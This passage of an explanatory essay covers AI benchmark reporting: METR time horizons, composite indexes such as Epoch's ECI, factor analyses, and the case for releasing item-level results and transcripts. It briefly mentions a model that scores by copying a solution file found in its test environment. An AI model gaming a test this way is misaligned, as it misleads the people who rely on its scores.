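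A mean success rate of 99% gives a good idea of how reliably a model would succeed on repeated attempts under the test conditions. A mean of 80% is less informative, because the model might always complete the same four-fifths of the tasks and always fail the rest, or it might have an 80% chance of success on every task and so usually fail at least once in five attempts.

### A curve reduced to one point

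METR's time horizon summarises a benchmark whose tasks take humans from a few seconds to more than 20 hours. The 50% time horizon is the task length, measured by how long a human expert needs, at which METR predicts an AI agent will succeed half the time. It does not measure how long the agent can work alone.

METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 20 November 2026), adds much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The figures below come from earlier task sets, mainly the set of 228 tasks in about 80 families that METR introduced in *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026).

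METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure. Skilled professionals attempt the tasks, and METR averages their successful times, using an expert's estimate where it has no reliable times. An agent then attempts each task six times. METR fits this curve to the results:

success probability = 1 / (1 + (*t* / *h*)^*β*)

Here *t* is the human time for the task, *h* is the 50% time horizon, and *β* controls how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The 80% time horizon is *h* × (1/4)^(1/*β*). Two invented models show what the 50% point leaves out:

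| | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Success on 30-minute tasks | Success on 8-hour tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steep curve (*β* = 2) | 2 hours | 1 hour | 94% | 6% |
| Shallow curve (*β* = 0.5) | 2 hours | 7.5 minutes | 67% | 33% |

The first model is the better choice for someone who wants to delegate half-hour tasks, while the second is the greater concern for someone worried about occasional success at very long tasks. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) quotes METR's figures for GPT-5, a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes and an 80% horizon of 25 minutes. The same curve would put the 99% horizon at about half a minute. METR doesn't report that figure, because measuring it would take many more very short tasks and a few broken tasks could distort it.

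A success rate of 50% at the horizon could also come from a model like S or one like V. On tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, never succeeded on another third and had mixed results on the rest. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found a similar pattern across 26 AI models. For 83% of the pairs of one model and one task, every attempt had the same outcome, compared with about 60% if success had depended only on the fitted curve. Human time therefore leaves out much of what makes a task easy or hard for a particular model.

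METR's intervals are wide. It computes them by resampling the task families, then the tasks within them, then the attempts. METR (2026) gives Claude Opus 4.5 a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. Cotra (2026) reports a horizon of about 12 hours for Opus 4.6, with an interval of 5.3 to 66 hours, in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. She explains that the intervals widen when a model solves nearly all the tasks, because few remain that could show where it starts to fail. Both models attempted the same tasks, so a paired comparison would be more precise than comparing these overlapping intervals.

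The curve's shape adds uncertainty that these intervals leave out. METR (2026) changed Opus 4.6's results to count every task shorter than 15 minutes as a success. This made the model's record strictly better, but its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. Removing the failures on easy tasks had made the fitted curve steeper, which also nearly doubled the 80% horizon to over 2 hours. A reader who saw only the 50% horizon would have thought the model had become worse.

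The curve also fit an earlier model's results poorly. *How to game the METR plot* points out that Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a horizon of 59 minutes despite succeeding on nearly 60% of tasks lasting one to two hours. It failed every task lasting two to four hours, which lowered the whole curve. Plotting the observed success rates beside the curve would let readers see such a mismatch.

Critics disagree about how far the 80% figures are off. *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* argues that METR's horizons overstate capability about tenfold at 80% success. Its reasoning is that the horizons describe a task of typical difficulty for its length, and that hard tasks lower the horizon more than easy ones raise it. But METR fits its curve to easy and hard tasks together, so the variation in difficulty already makes the curve shallower. Other reasonable curves that METR tried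 often raised the 80% horizons of recent models, by up to 100%.

Equal multiples of the time horizon may not represent equal progress either. Nguyen and Fithian estimated how hard each task was for AI models and found that average difficulty changed little across tasks that take humans between 2 and 30 minutes. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

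The time horizon is better suited to tracking a trend than to describing one model. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. The estimated doubling time of the horizons changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. But a systematic error in the human times as large as the typical difference between people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

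## Combining several benchmarks: one index or several scores

METR's time horizon summarises one collection of tasks, but new models usually come with results on a dozen or more benchmarks. Readers who want one ranking need a rule for combining these results into a single number, called a composite index. Every rule gives each benchmark a weight, even if nobody chose the weights.

### Averages, win rates and medians

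Suppose three invented models take five tests, all marked out of 100:

| | Maths | Coding | Science | Tool use | Reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model P | 50 | 48 | 52 | 46 | 99 |
| Model Q | 55 | 53 | 56 | 51 | 45 |
| Model R | 32 | 30 | 60 | 58 | 61 |

Each of the three comes first under at least one common rule:

| Rule | P | Q | R | Leader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 59 | 52 | 48 | P |
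| Mean win rate | 40% | 60% | 50% | Q |
| Median | 50 | 53 | 58 | R |
| Mean without the best and worst score | 50 | 53 | 50 | Q |

P has the highest mean because it scored 99 in reading. Q beats P on the other four tests, and P would lose the lead if reading's weight fell from 20% to below about 8%. A test's influence also depends on how far apart the models' scores are. If every model scores between 90 and 92 on a test with a 20% weight, that test can add at most 0.4 points to the gap between two models' overall scores, while a test with a 5% weight and scores from 20 to 80 can add 3.

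Real indexes contain similar choices. The Intelligence Index from the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis is a weighted average of nine tests in four categories worth 25% each. Its 40 physics problems make up 10% of the total and its 3,000 general-knowledge questions make up 15%, so one physics problem counts about 50 times as much as one knowledge question. Another test produces an Elo rating, which the company converts by subtracting 500 and dividing by 2,000. Because that test has a 15% weight, a lead of 100 Elo points adds 0.75 points to the index, but it would add 1.5 if the company divided by 1,000 instead.

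The weights also change over time. GDPval-AA, a test of professional tasks, had the largest weight (20%) in the version that Artificial Analysis (2026) announced in June, but the current version doesn't include it. A model can therefore move up or down between versions even if the model itself hasn't changed.

Win rates avoid the problem of units. *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* (Gordienko, Schollmeyer and colleagues, 2026) treats benchmarks as voters and models as candidates. A model's mean win rate is the share of other models it beats, averaged over the benchmarks. If there are no ties, ranking models by mean win rate gives the same order as the Borda count, a voting rule that awards points by position. Only the order of the models on each benchmark matters, so P gains no more from its 38-point lead in reading than Q does from its 5-point lead in maths.

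Win rates also depend on which other models are included. Q leads R by 60% to 50%, but R beats Q on three of the five tests, so without P, R would lead by 60% to 40%. Ranking each pair by who wins more tests doesn't produce a consistent order here either, because Q beats P on four tests, P beats R on three and R beats Q on three.

Ratings fitted to people's votes between pairs of models, as on Chatbot Arena, can hide disagreement too. *Pluralistic Leaderboards* (2026) shows that different patterns of preference can lead to identical pairwise results. For example, if half of users rank the models P, Q, R and the other half rank them R, Q, P, every pair splits evenly and all three models get the same rating. The ratings are also equal if half rank them Q, P, R and half R, P, Q, even though Q is now the favourite of half the users instead of none.

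A median protects against one extreme score but ignores how high or low many of the others are. R leads on the median and would still lead if it scored zero in both maths and coding. In research on programs trained to play video games, many papers reported the median score across a set of 26 Atari games, because game scores have no common upper limit and one game could dominate the mean. Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021) pointed out in *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* that a program could score zero on nearly half the games without lowering its median. The median was also so noisy that a reliable comparison took 50 to 100 training runs, while most papers used 3 to 10.

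They recommended the interquartile mean, which drops the lowest and highest quarters of the scores and averages the rest. The last row of the table approximates this. The dropped scores can come from different tests for each model. Reading is dropped for both P and Q, because it is P's best score and Q's worst. Outliers distort the average less on most language model benchmarks than on Atari, because scores can't exceed 100%. A robust average may also remove the unusual strength that a buyer needs.

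### How the Epoch Capabilities Index works

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) estimates the difficulty of each benchmark and the capability of each model together. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, developed the method, and the index now combines 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*. The equation in Epoch AI's *Methodology* resembles the ability-minus-difficulty equation that NIST used, but it predicts the score on a whole benchmark:

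expected score = 1 / (1 + *e*^(−*α* × (*C* − *D*)))

Here *C* is the model's capability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty and *α* is its slope. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%. The slope sets how quickly scores rise around that point. WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks, and ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, both have a difficulty of 145.4 in Epoch's example, but WeirdML's slope is 0.08 and ARC-AGI's is 0.21. A model needs about 35 more points of capability to go from 20% to 80% on WeirdML, and about 13 more on ARC-AGI.

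Most models have scores on only some of the benchmarks. Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores for 179 models and 38 benchmarks, or 19% of the possible total. Models with scores on several benchmarks make it possible to put those benchmarks on one scale. Suppose two tests both have a slope of 0.1, and an old model scores 50% on the easy one and 12% on the hard one. The model's capability equals the difficulty of the easy test and is 20 points below that of the hard test, so the hard test is 20 points harder. A new model that scores 50% on the hard test is therefore 20 points above the old model, even with no score on the easy test. The full calculation fits all such overlaps at once. Where few models have scores in both of two groups of benchmarks, one unusual result can shift every comparison between the groups.

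Epoch now fits the equation with a Bayesian method. *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Barry, 2026) explains that this gives better-justified estimates of uncertainty. Epoch includes a model only if at least four of its scores lie between 10% and 90%. Finally, it rescales the results so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet is at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 in November 2026, according to *The Epoch Brief* (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026).

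The slopes act as weights in this method, though nobody sets them by hand. If ARC-AGI and WeirdML are equally noisy and a model scores near 50% on both, one percentage point on ARC-AGI changes its estimated capability 2.6 times as much as one on WeirdML. A model that scores 65% on WeirdML and 45% on ARC-AGI has a higher mean than a model that scores 50% and 56% (55% against 53%), but the second model is nearly one point ahead on the fitted scale.

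The equation never reaches 100%, so Epoch records perfect scores as 99.9%. On ARC-AGI alone, a score of 99.9% would imply a capability of 178, while recording it as 99% would imply 167. A model's other scores reduce the effect, but Tim H (2026) points out in *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped* that the choice still matters.

The choice of benchmarks can also change which model leads. Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* keeps the benchmarks' difficulties and slopes fixed and re-estimates each model's capability using only the benchmarks from one subject. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that GPT-6 Astra led Claude Fable 5.1  166 to 164 overall but trailed it 164 to 167 on software engineering. For models that score near 50%, a 3-point difference in ECI corresponds to about 6 percentage points on a benchmark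 like WeirdML and 16 on one like ARC-AGI.

### How many numbers the scores support

One number would be enough to rank models if all benchmarks put them in the same order. Epoch AI compared pairs of benchmarks that shared at least five models and found a median rank correlation of 0.73, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. The median was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category, such as mathematics, and 0.68 across categories. If scores follow bell curves, a correlation of 0.73 means that two benchmarks rank a given pair of models in opposite orders about 23% of the time.

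Principal component analysis is another way to count the dimensions. It finds the weighted sum of benchmark scores that captures the most variation between models, then a second sum, uncorrelated with the first, that captures the most of what remains, and so on. In Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, the first component captured about half the variance, and its largest weights were positive. The second was statistically borderline. Models that scored high on it did well at computer use and office tasks and relatively badly at vision and very hard mathematics.

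The five models highest on the second component were all versions of Claude, and the five lowest all came from OpenAI. GPT-5 and the much weaker GPT-4o-mini were both at the low end, so the component can separate two models of similar overall level. Many scores were missing and Epoch estimated them from similar cases, so these proportions are approximate. Ho and colleagues found a related pattern: several Claude models did better on a coding benchmark and worse on a visual one than a single capability value predicted, while Gemini models tended to do the reverse.

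*AI Cartography* (Hardy, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) analysed more than 4,000 models using their answers to individual questions, which provide more detail than benchmark scores. It compared several explanations of why a model's answers are correlated, and tested them on pairs of one correct and one wrong answer left out of the analysis. A single general factor gave the correct answer the higher probability in 90% of pairs. Adding a separate factor for each benchmark raised this to 95%. Separate factors without a general one also reached 95%, but they couldn't explain why scores on different benchmarks rise together. Many of the models were variants of the same few originals, so they provide less independent evidence than 4,000 unrelated models would.

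Krumdick, Wiemerslage and colleagues (2026), in *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks*, tested whether estimating several abilities instead of one better predicts a model's scores on new tasks. They collected answers from 65 models on 163 tasks. Using a new model's answers to only 16 questions, a method with several abilities predicted its scores on 112 other tasks with an average error below 7 percentage points, and did so more accurately than a method with one ability. The better method still included a general ability that affected every question. The main analysis left out reasoning models, which limits how far the results apply to current systems.

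### Zhu's two tests of the same leaderboard

Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, asked whether benchmarks of economic work, such as professional documents and banking tasks, measure something that a general score misses. A structural test and a predictive test on the same data gave opposite answers. Zhu saved a copy of the Artificial Analysis leaderboard on 6 July 2026 and kept twelve benchmarks, four of which cover economic work, and 421 configurations, each of which is one model at one reasoning setting. The main tests used the 96 configurations that had scores on all twelve benchmarks.

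The structural test compares the components in the data with those in a table of random numbers of the same size. Each of the 12 benchmarks counts for one unit of variance. The first component had 9.53 units, or 79.4% of the total, above the 1.79 that random numbers would rarely exceed. The second had 0.91, below its threshold of 1.57, so the test kept one factor. The economic benchmarks did not form a separate factor.

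For the predictive test, Zhu hid one economic benchmark at a time and predicted its scores from the other eleven, using either their plain average or three factors. The table shows how much the three factors reduced the mean squared error, in units where the variance of each benchmark is 1:

| Prediction method | Reduction in error from using three factors |
|---|---|
| Ridge regression (linear) | 0.037 |
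| Elastic net (linear) | 0.036 |
| Gradient boosting (trees) | −0.18 |
| Random forest (trees) | −0.23 |

With ridge regression, the most accurate method, the average predicted 77% of the variation and the three factors predicted 81%. The 95% interval for the reduction in unexplained variation was 0.019 to 0.055. The gain was clear for three of the four economic benchmarks individually. The average gain was slightly larger for the eight other benchmarks, so the extra information was not specific to economic work.

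The two results can both hold because the tests have different thresholds. The second component accounts for 7.6% of the variance, and random data on 96 configurations can easily have a larger second component. But a small component can still improve predictions if it affects many benchmarks in a regular way. The structural threshold is also strict for data like these, because only 2.47 units of variance remain after the first component, compared with about 10 in random data. The second component accounts for more than a third of those 2.47 units.

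The results from tree-based methods make the predictive finding less secure. These methods sort models into groups by cutoffs, such as a factor score above 0.5, and predict the average of each group. With only 96 configurations, using three inputs probably gave the tree-based methods more chances to fit noise. They were less accurate than the linear methods when the average score was the only input, which is a reason to trust the linear results more. However, Zhu didn't specify in the advance plan which method would decide the question.

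The single index in the test was also a plain average, so some of the gain may come from better weights instead of extra dimensions. When Zhu hid one economic benchmark, the other three stayed among the predictors, so he accepts that the test can't show that economic benchmarks add information the rest lack. The test still shows that a single average discards some information useful for predicting other benchmarks, which is a reason to publish the separate scores.

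### What a dominant factor leaves open

The size of the first factor depends partly on which models are in the table. Suppose scores on two benchmarks both rise with release date, and this trend alone gives each benchmark's scores a standard deviation of 20 points across the models. Each benchmark also has independent variation with a standard deviation of 8 points. The correlation between them is then 400 / (400 + 64), or 0.86, but it would be zero among models released on the same day.

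Almost any benchmark will rank models in the same order when they are as far apart as those in METR's data, which run from GPT-2 XL, released in 2019, to Claude Opus 4.5 in 2025. Epoch gives this warning about its own correlations. In Zhu's data, release date predicted half the variation in the leading factor. Removing the date trend lowered that factor's share of the benchmarks' common variance from 74.5% to 59.6%, but the size of the drop is very uncertain, with a 95% interval from −5 to 33 percentage points.

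Correlation between benchmarks also doesn't show that one underlying ability produces the scores. Epoch describes two possible explanations. In the "deep" one, a model gets better at everything because a single general ability improves. In the "contingent" one, developers work separately on mathematics, coding and vision, and the scores rise together because customers want all three. Both would produce a large first component, but they predict different results on a task nobody has trained for. Epoch treats the second component as slight evidence for the contingent explanation, since Anthropic's focus on coding agents did not make its models equally strong in advanced mathematics.

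Finally, a component that accounts for little of the total variance can still decide a particular choice. Suppose general level contributes 80 units of variance across all models and skill at agent tasks contributes 8. Among only the latest models from the leading companies, general level might contribute 4 units and agent skill still 8, so a buyer choosing among those models would find more variation in agent skill than in general level.

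### When the test-takers include people

A single index fails more obviously when the comparison includes people. Most people solve abstract visual puzzles such as ARC-AGI almost perfectly but do no better than guessing on graduate-level science questions. Many models show the opposite pattern. Every slope in the ECI equation is positive, so a test-taker with a higher capability should score higher on every benchmark, and no single capability value can put people above a model on the puzzles and below it on the science questions.

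An extended version of the index that measures four abilities can represent both. Its scales roughly cover abstract puzzles, scientific knowledge, agent tasks and older question-answering tests. In the summer of 2026, the best models scored above every human group on the science scale and below human experts on the puzzle scale. On agent tasks, they roughly matched skilled generalists. Averaging these results would hide where people are still better, which is what matters most to an employer.

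The extra scales require more assumptions. Scores exist for only 6% of the possible pairs of test-taker and benchmark, and repeated fits of the four-ability version at first produced different sets of scales. The fits produced the same scales only after its makers added two assumptions, that experts are at least as good as generalists at everything and that each new model in a family tends to improve on the last. Even then, four of ten fits placed the human groups differently. People appear to lead on the older question-answering tests mainly because nobody has run those tests on recent models.

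### A scale without natural units

An index of 170 is higher than one of 160, but the size of the gap has no obvious meaning. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* argues that AI capability has no natural unit like the degree Celsius. The ECI's S-shaped curve determines which score gains count as equal. For example, a rise from 50% to 88% on a benchmark counts the same as a rise from 88% to 98%. Under another common curve, based on the normal distribution, the second rise counts for about a fifth less than the first, and the data rarely show which curve is right.

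The choice between published measures makes a larger difference. Ho and colleagues found that METR's time horizon rises exponentially with their capability score. The same progress can therefore appear as a steady gain of 0.55 units a year on their score or as a time horizon that grows 7.6-fold every year. Few people would say that Claude Opus 4.6 was a bigger advance over Opus 4.5 than Opus 4.5 was over having no AI at all, but their time horizons of about 12 hours and under 5 hours would imply this if each extra hour represented the same gain in capability.

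The essay also argues that benchmark designers aim their tests at current models, so a steady trend may partly reflect test design. The ECI can separate this effect from improvement in the models only by assuming that every benchmark follows the same curve apart from its difficulty and slope. Without that assumption, the scores can be used to rank models but not to measure the gaps between them.

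The index's lack of natural units weakens claims that progress is speeding up or that one release was twice as big a jump as another. It doesn't affect claims that depend only on how models rank. For example, Epoch AI found that GPT-4 stayed at the top of the index for about a year, longer than any model since. OpenAI's o1 had the next longest stay, at just over three months. Reporting several scores instead of one doesn't solve the problem, because separate scores for mathematics and coding have no natural units either.

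### What one index does well

A single benchmark is a poor way to follow progress for long, because the best models eventually all score near the top. Epoch AI estimates that benchmarks reach this point, called saturation, within one to three years. A weighted average then has to drop the old test, as Artificial Analysis did with an instruction-following test in June 2026, and its new scores can't be compared with its old ones. A fitted scale can keep the easy benchmarks and add harder ones, and Epoch AI notes that it can compare models that never took the same test.

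Combining benchmarks also reduces noise. If each of twelve scores has an independent error of 4 points, their average has an error of 1.2 points. Averaging does not remove an error that affects all twelve, such as one caused by a harness that suits one company's models.

Ho and colleagues found that their index accounted for 85% of the variation in the logarithm of METR's time horizon (*R*² = 0.85). The median *R*² for the 18 individual benchmarks with enough data was 0.62. This supports using the index to summarize broad progress, though release date probably inflates both figures. It is much weaker evidence that a reader can use the index to choose between two models released in the same month.

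### Matching the number of scores to the decision

An evaluator can start with one index and add another score only if that score could change some reader's choice and is based on enough questions to measure the difference. If a coding score never changes which model a reader would choose, it adds nothing for that reader. If it would change the choice but has an interval of ±15 points, the evaluator needs more questions before relying on it.

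| Decision | Scores to use |
|---|---|
| Following progress over several years | One fitted index with its interval |
| Choosing among current models for one kind of work | The score for that work, with the index as background |
| Choosing one model for mixed work | A score for each kind of work, weighted by the buyer's own mix |
| Judging a dangerous capability | The score for that capability, outside any average |
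| Comparing models with people | A separate score for each broad skill |

The row on dangerous capabilities matters because an average can hide them. Epoch AI's *FAQ* says that a highly specialised model may have a low ECI even if it is very capable in its own field. A model with a modest ECI could still be the best available at breaking into networks.

When a buyer's work mixes several tasks, weighting the scores to match that work can reverse a published ranking. Model R has the lowest mean of the three invented models. But for a company whose work is 80% tool use and 20% coding, R's weighted mean is 52.4, ahead of Q at 51.4 and P at 46.4. The company can calculate these weighted means only if the evaluator has published the separate scores.

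## Deciding how much of the raw results to publish

Readers can use more detailed results for more than weighting scores to match a buyer's own work. The evaluator has already collected every outcome in the results table and only has to decide how much of it to release, and to whom.

### Five levels of disclosure

Each level in this table includes everything in the rows above it:

| What the evaluator publishes | What a reader can check |
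|---|---|
| Headline score | Which model scored higher |
| Score with interval and settings | Whether chance could explain a gap, and whether two scores came from similar tests |
| Breakdown by topic or difficulty | Where the model does badly, and how it would score on a different mix of those groups |
| Outcome for each question and run | Paired differences, suspicious questions, and any other grouping or summary |
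| Full transcripts | Why attempts succeeded or failed, and whether the grader marked them correctly |

The fourth level, item-level results, adds the most for someone who wants to reanalyse a test. It is the first level that allows a paired comparison, such as the one between models A and B, because a breakdown by topic doesn't show which questions each model solved. A reader can even pair models that different evaluators tested, as long as both evaluators used the same questions and numbered them the same way.

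A breakdown lets readers reweight the results, but only by the groups the evaluator chose. Scores by subject are little help to a reader who cares about long documents. Summaries also limit what readers can calculate later. For example, they can calculate pass^5 from five columns of outcomes but not from their mean.

Item-level results also help readers find faulty questions. If the strongest models all fail a question that weak models solve, the answer key may be wrong, and a reader can drop the question and recalculate the score. Such errors can distort other measures more than accuracy. For example, an agent that solves a task correctly and confidently looks overconfident if the answer key is wrong. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) reports that removing tasks with known grading errors from τ-bench improved nearly every agent's predictability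 scores.

Readers need transcripts to find out why an attempt succeeded or failed. The Princeton researchers used a language model to check τ-bench transcripts against a list of rules and found that the most common violation was charging or refunding the wrong amount. A results file would show nothing more than a 0 for such an attempt. It would also show a 1 for a model that copied the solution file it found in the test environment.

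### The case for item-level results

In a 2023 *Science* article, *Rethink reporting of evaluation results in AI*, Burnell, Schellaert and colleagues made an early case for publishing both breakdowns and item-level results. In one of their examples, a system classified faces as male or female with 90% accuracy. A breakdown showed that it misclassified 34.5% of women with darker skin but only 0.8% of men with lighter skin. The average also depended on the mix of faces in the test, so testing the same system only on light-skinned faces would have raised its accuracy sharply.

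A breakdown like this requires someone to suspect that skin colour matters and to label the faces, but item-level results can reveal patterns that nobody was looking for. In another of the article's examples, an AI system was better overall than six radiologists at screening for breast cancer, yet it missed several cancers that all six had found. Those cases are a reason to use both the system and radiologists, but a hospital that saw only the overall scores might replace its radiologists.

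Burnell and colleagues asked evaluators to publish every recorded result for every question, including response times and traces where they exist, along with labels for each question's features. They cited a 2018 analysis in which only 4% of papers at leading AI venues fully reported their results. They acknowledged that labelling questions takes work and that small groups of questions can show differences that are only chance. Evaluators should therefore choose the important groups in advance and correct for the number of comparisons.

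The article argues from striking cases, which don't show how often item-level results would change a conclusion. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases*, looked for problems in widely used benchmarks. They built OpenEval, an archive that stores questions, model settings, responses and scores in one format. It holds more than 10.7 million responses from 444 models to more than 160,000 questions.

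One analysis covered 567 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test, and 66 models released before November 2023. For each question, the researchers calculated the correlation between a model's success on it and its total score on the others. One question had a correlation of 0.84, so strong models usually solved it and weak ones usually didn't. Other questions had correlations near zero or below, and some models that did well on the rest of the test did worse on these.

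A low correlation is a reason to inspect a question but doesn't prove that it is faulty. The question may test a different skill, or nearly every model may solve it. With 66 models, chance alone would typically give an unrelated question a correlation of about 0.12, positive or negative. MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to MMLU, had a smaller share of questions with low correlations, as its designers intended. But its results came from 72 newer models, which may explain part of the difference.

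A second analysis found a more serious problem in bAbI Task 15, a test of simple deduction. A typical question states that wolves are afraid of mice and that Emily is a wolf, then asks what Emily is afraid of. The researchers grouped questions that the same models tended to get right or wrong, and the groups matched the answers almost perfectly:

| Correct answer | Group 1 | Group 2 | Group 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
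| Mouse | 225 | 0 | 0 |
| Cat | 221 | 3 | 0 |
| Wolf | 6 | 326 | 0 |
| Sheep | 0 | 0 | 240 |

If the test measured only deduction, a model's accuracy shouldn't depend on which animal was the answer. Some models seem to favour particular animals, perhaps because people fear wolves more often than sheep. A model that answered "wolf" every time would score about 33% without deducing anything. The average doesn't show this preference, and a breakdown by difficulty wouldn't either.

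The third analysis suggests that the usual breakdown by subject may not be the most useful one. On MMLU-Pro, the four factors that best explained differences between models looked like kinds of thinking, such as multi-step calculation and recall of facts. Questions from one subject could belong to different factors. This result is more tentative because GPT-5 proposed the factor names, which the researchers then revised, and because the researchers call the findings descriptive.

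### Costs and partial remedies

The most common objection to releasing item-level data is that test questions will end up in training data. Jiang and colleagues reply that developers can use published questions to filter their training data, and that outsiders can use published responses to investigate suspected leaks. Filtering depends on developers wanting to do it, however. ISED, Canada's innovation department, warns in *What information should AI evaluators share?* that developers can use released questions to generate similar ones for training, so evaluators would have to withhold a large proportion of a test to reduce the risk substantially. This concern matters more while a benchmark is in use than after the best models all score near the top, when there is little left to protect.

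Evaluators can publish outcomes without publishing the questions by giving each question a random number and releasing rows such as "question 417, spreadsheets, run 3, success". Each question must keep the same number for every model, or readers can't make paired comparisons. The file should leave out the model's responses, which often repeat parts of the question. Readers can then calculate intervals, both variances and pass^k, and can reweight by any label in the file. If a question looks faulty, they can't inspect it, but they can report its number to the evaluator.

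Other remedies involve different sacrifices:

| Remedy | What the public can still do | What the public loses |
|---|---|---|
| Masked question numbers | Compare models in pairs and calculate new summaries | The ability to inspect questions |
| Holding back some questions | Check the released questions in full | Any check on the rest |
| Access for vetted researchers only | Read the researchers' conclusions | Independent checks by anyone else |
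| Release after a fixed delay | Check everything eventually | Checks while the result is new |

Holding back some questions can also help an evaluator detect leaks. Suppose an evaluator splits 1,000 questions at random into a released half and a private half, and a model scores 70% on the released half and 62% on the private half. The standard error of the difference is 3 points, so chance would produce a gap of at least 8 points less than 1% of the time. A leak that raised the released score by only 2 points would probably go unnoticed.

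A test of biological or cyber capabilities may contain working instructions for causing harm, and readers of a report on jailbreaks (prompts that defeat a model's safeguards) may learn how to write them. Results can be risky even when published without the test questions. Amironesei and Dunietz (2026), in *Guidance and Templates for Public-Facing AI Documentation*, a NIST draft, point out that malicious actors can use the same evaluation results that help others judge whether a model suits them. For example, a detailed breakdown might show an attacker which stages of an attack a model can handle.

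ISED recommends giving the public enough detail to understand the result, trusted bodies such as government institutes more sensitive material under controls, and the developer the details of any vulnerabilities. When evaluators withhold a dataset, ISED asks them to explain how they created and validated it and to provide invented examples where possible. Outsiders still have to trust that explanation, so a second trusted body should have access to the original data.

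Confidentiality mostly affects transcripts, which may contain customers' data or a company's private instructions to the model. Results recorded as 1s and 0s rarely reveal either. According to Burnell and colleagues, researchers also fear that others will publish follow-up work first or find flaws in their systems. Researchers can delay release to protect their follow-up work, but the possibility of finding flaws is a good reason for readers to want the data.

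Outcomes take up little storage, but transcripts can take up a lot. The 15,840 outcomes in the LeetCode experiment would fit in a file of about one megabyte. A single agent attempt that uses 30 million tokens could fill as much as 120 megabytes, at roughly four characters per token. Jiang and colleagues note that evaluators already have the responses, so publishing them requires no new model runs, only conversion, checking and uploading. Combining results from many groups is harder, because someone has to coordinate contributors and maintain the archive for years.

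More data also takes more of the reader's attention. The best way to protect that attention is to publish in layers, with the score on the first page, the breakdown on the next, and the raw results in a file for anyone who wants them. Reuel and colleagues built two views of the same records after interviewing 12 evaluators, engineers and policy specialists. The research view lists each missing setting by name, while the summary view describes the same gap in a plain warning, such as "How this model was prompted during testing is not documented."

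### What evaluators publish now

Most published scores don't reach the second level, a score reported with its interval and settings. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 articles on language model benchmarks from leading conferences and found that only 16.0% reported uncertainty estimates or statistical tests when comparing results.

Reuel and colleagues found that settings are missing even more often. They analysed 101,843 published results, which they grouped into about 50,000 combinations of model, benchmark and metric:

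| What they checked | Result |
|---|---|
| At least one basic setting missing | 96.5% of combinations |
| Temperature missing | 93.9% |
| Maximum response length missing | 95.6% |
| Plan and limits missing, for agent benchmarks | 100% |
| Documentation completed for the median benchmark | 10.7% |

For 180 pairs of model and benchmark, both the developer and an independent evaluator had published results. The independent reports included 16.6% of the basic settings on average, and the developers' reports included none.

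These figures probably overstate how much evaluators keep secret. Reuel and colleagues drew on leaderboards, evaluation software and community contributions, so they may have missed a temperature setting that a developer reported only in an appendix. However, a reader who consults the same leaderboard would also miss it.

Independent checks are also rare. For 98.2% of the pairs of model and benchmark, only one party had reported results. Where several organisations had reported the same metric, their scores differed by more than the 5% threshold in 94 of 181 cases. That proportion is worrying, though the threshold makes no allowance for chance. Even with identical settings, two single runs on the same 100 questions would differ by more than 5 points about 44% of the time for model V and about 8% of the time for model S. Without the number of questions and the outcomes on each, a reader can't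 tell which of the 94 disagreements need an explanation other than chance.

### What official guidance asks for

NIST's main guidance on reporting is NIST AI 800-2, a set of voluntary practices. According to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, the agency released it as an initial public draft in January 2026 and accepted comments until 31 March. It was apparently still a draft in July, when the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science linked to that version in its own guidance.

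In its draft best practices, NIST asks evaluators to report confidence intervals or standard errors and to avoid claims that go beyond what the benchmark covers (Smith, 2026, *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices*). It is less demanding about raw results. Princeton University quotes its advice to "consider reporting both aggregate statistics and item-level results" and adds that NIST describes the release of transcripts as an emerging practice. The Princeton researchers want NIST to also ask for the variance between runs on each task and to treat transcripts as a prerequisite for evaluating the safety of agents. Their τ-bench findings support the second request, since a final score can't show which rules an agent broke during a task.

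ISED asks all evaluators to share at least five things:

- the purpose of the test and the uses it applies to
- the method, including how the evaluator graded the answers
- the exact model and settings
- the limitations, including statistical uncertainty
- any conflicts of interest

ISED favors transparency by default and recommends confidence intervals for almost all evaluations. In its example, a model that gets 83 of 100 questions right has an interval of 74% to 89%, so a model that gets 87 may not be better. Item-level results wouldn't show whether it is, even if the second model got the same 83 right plus four more, because four questions are too few to rule out chance. The minimum list doesn't include item-level results, but an evaluator who follows it would be well ahead of current practice.

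### A model report

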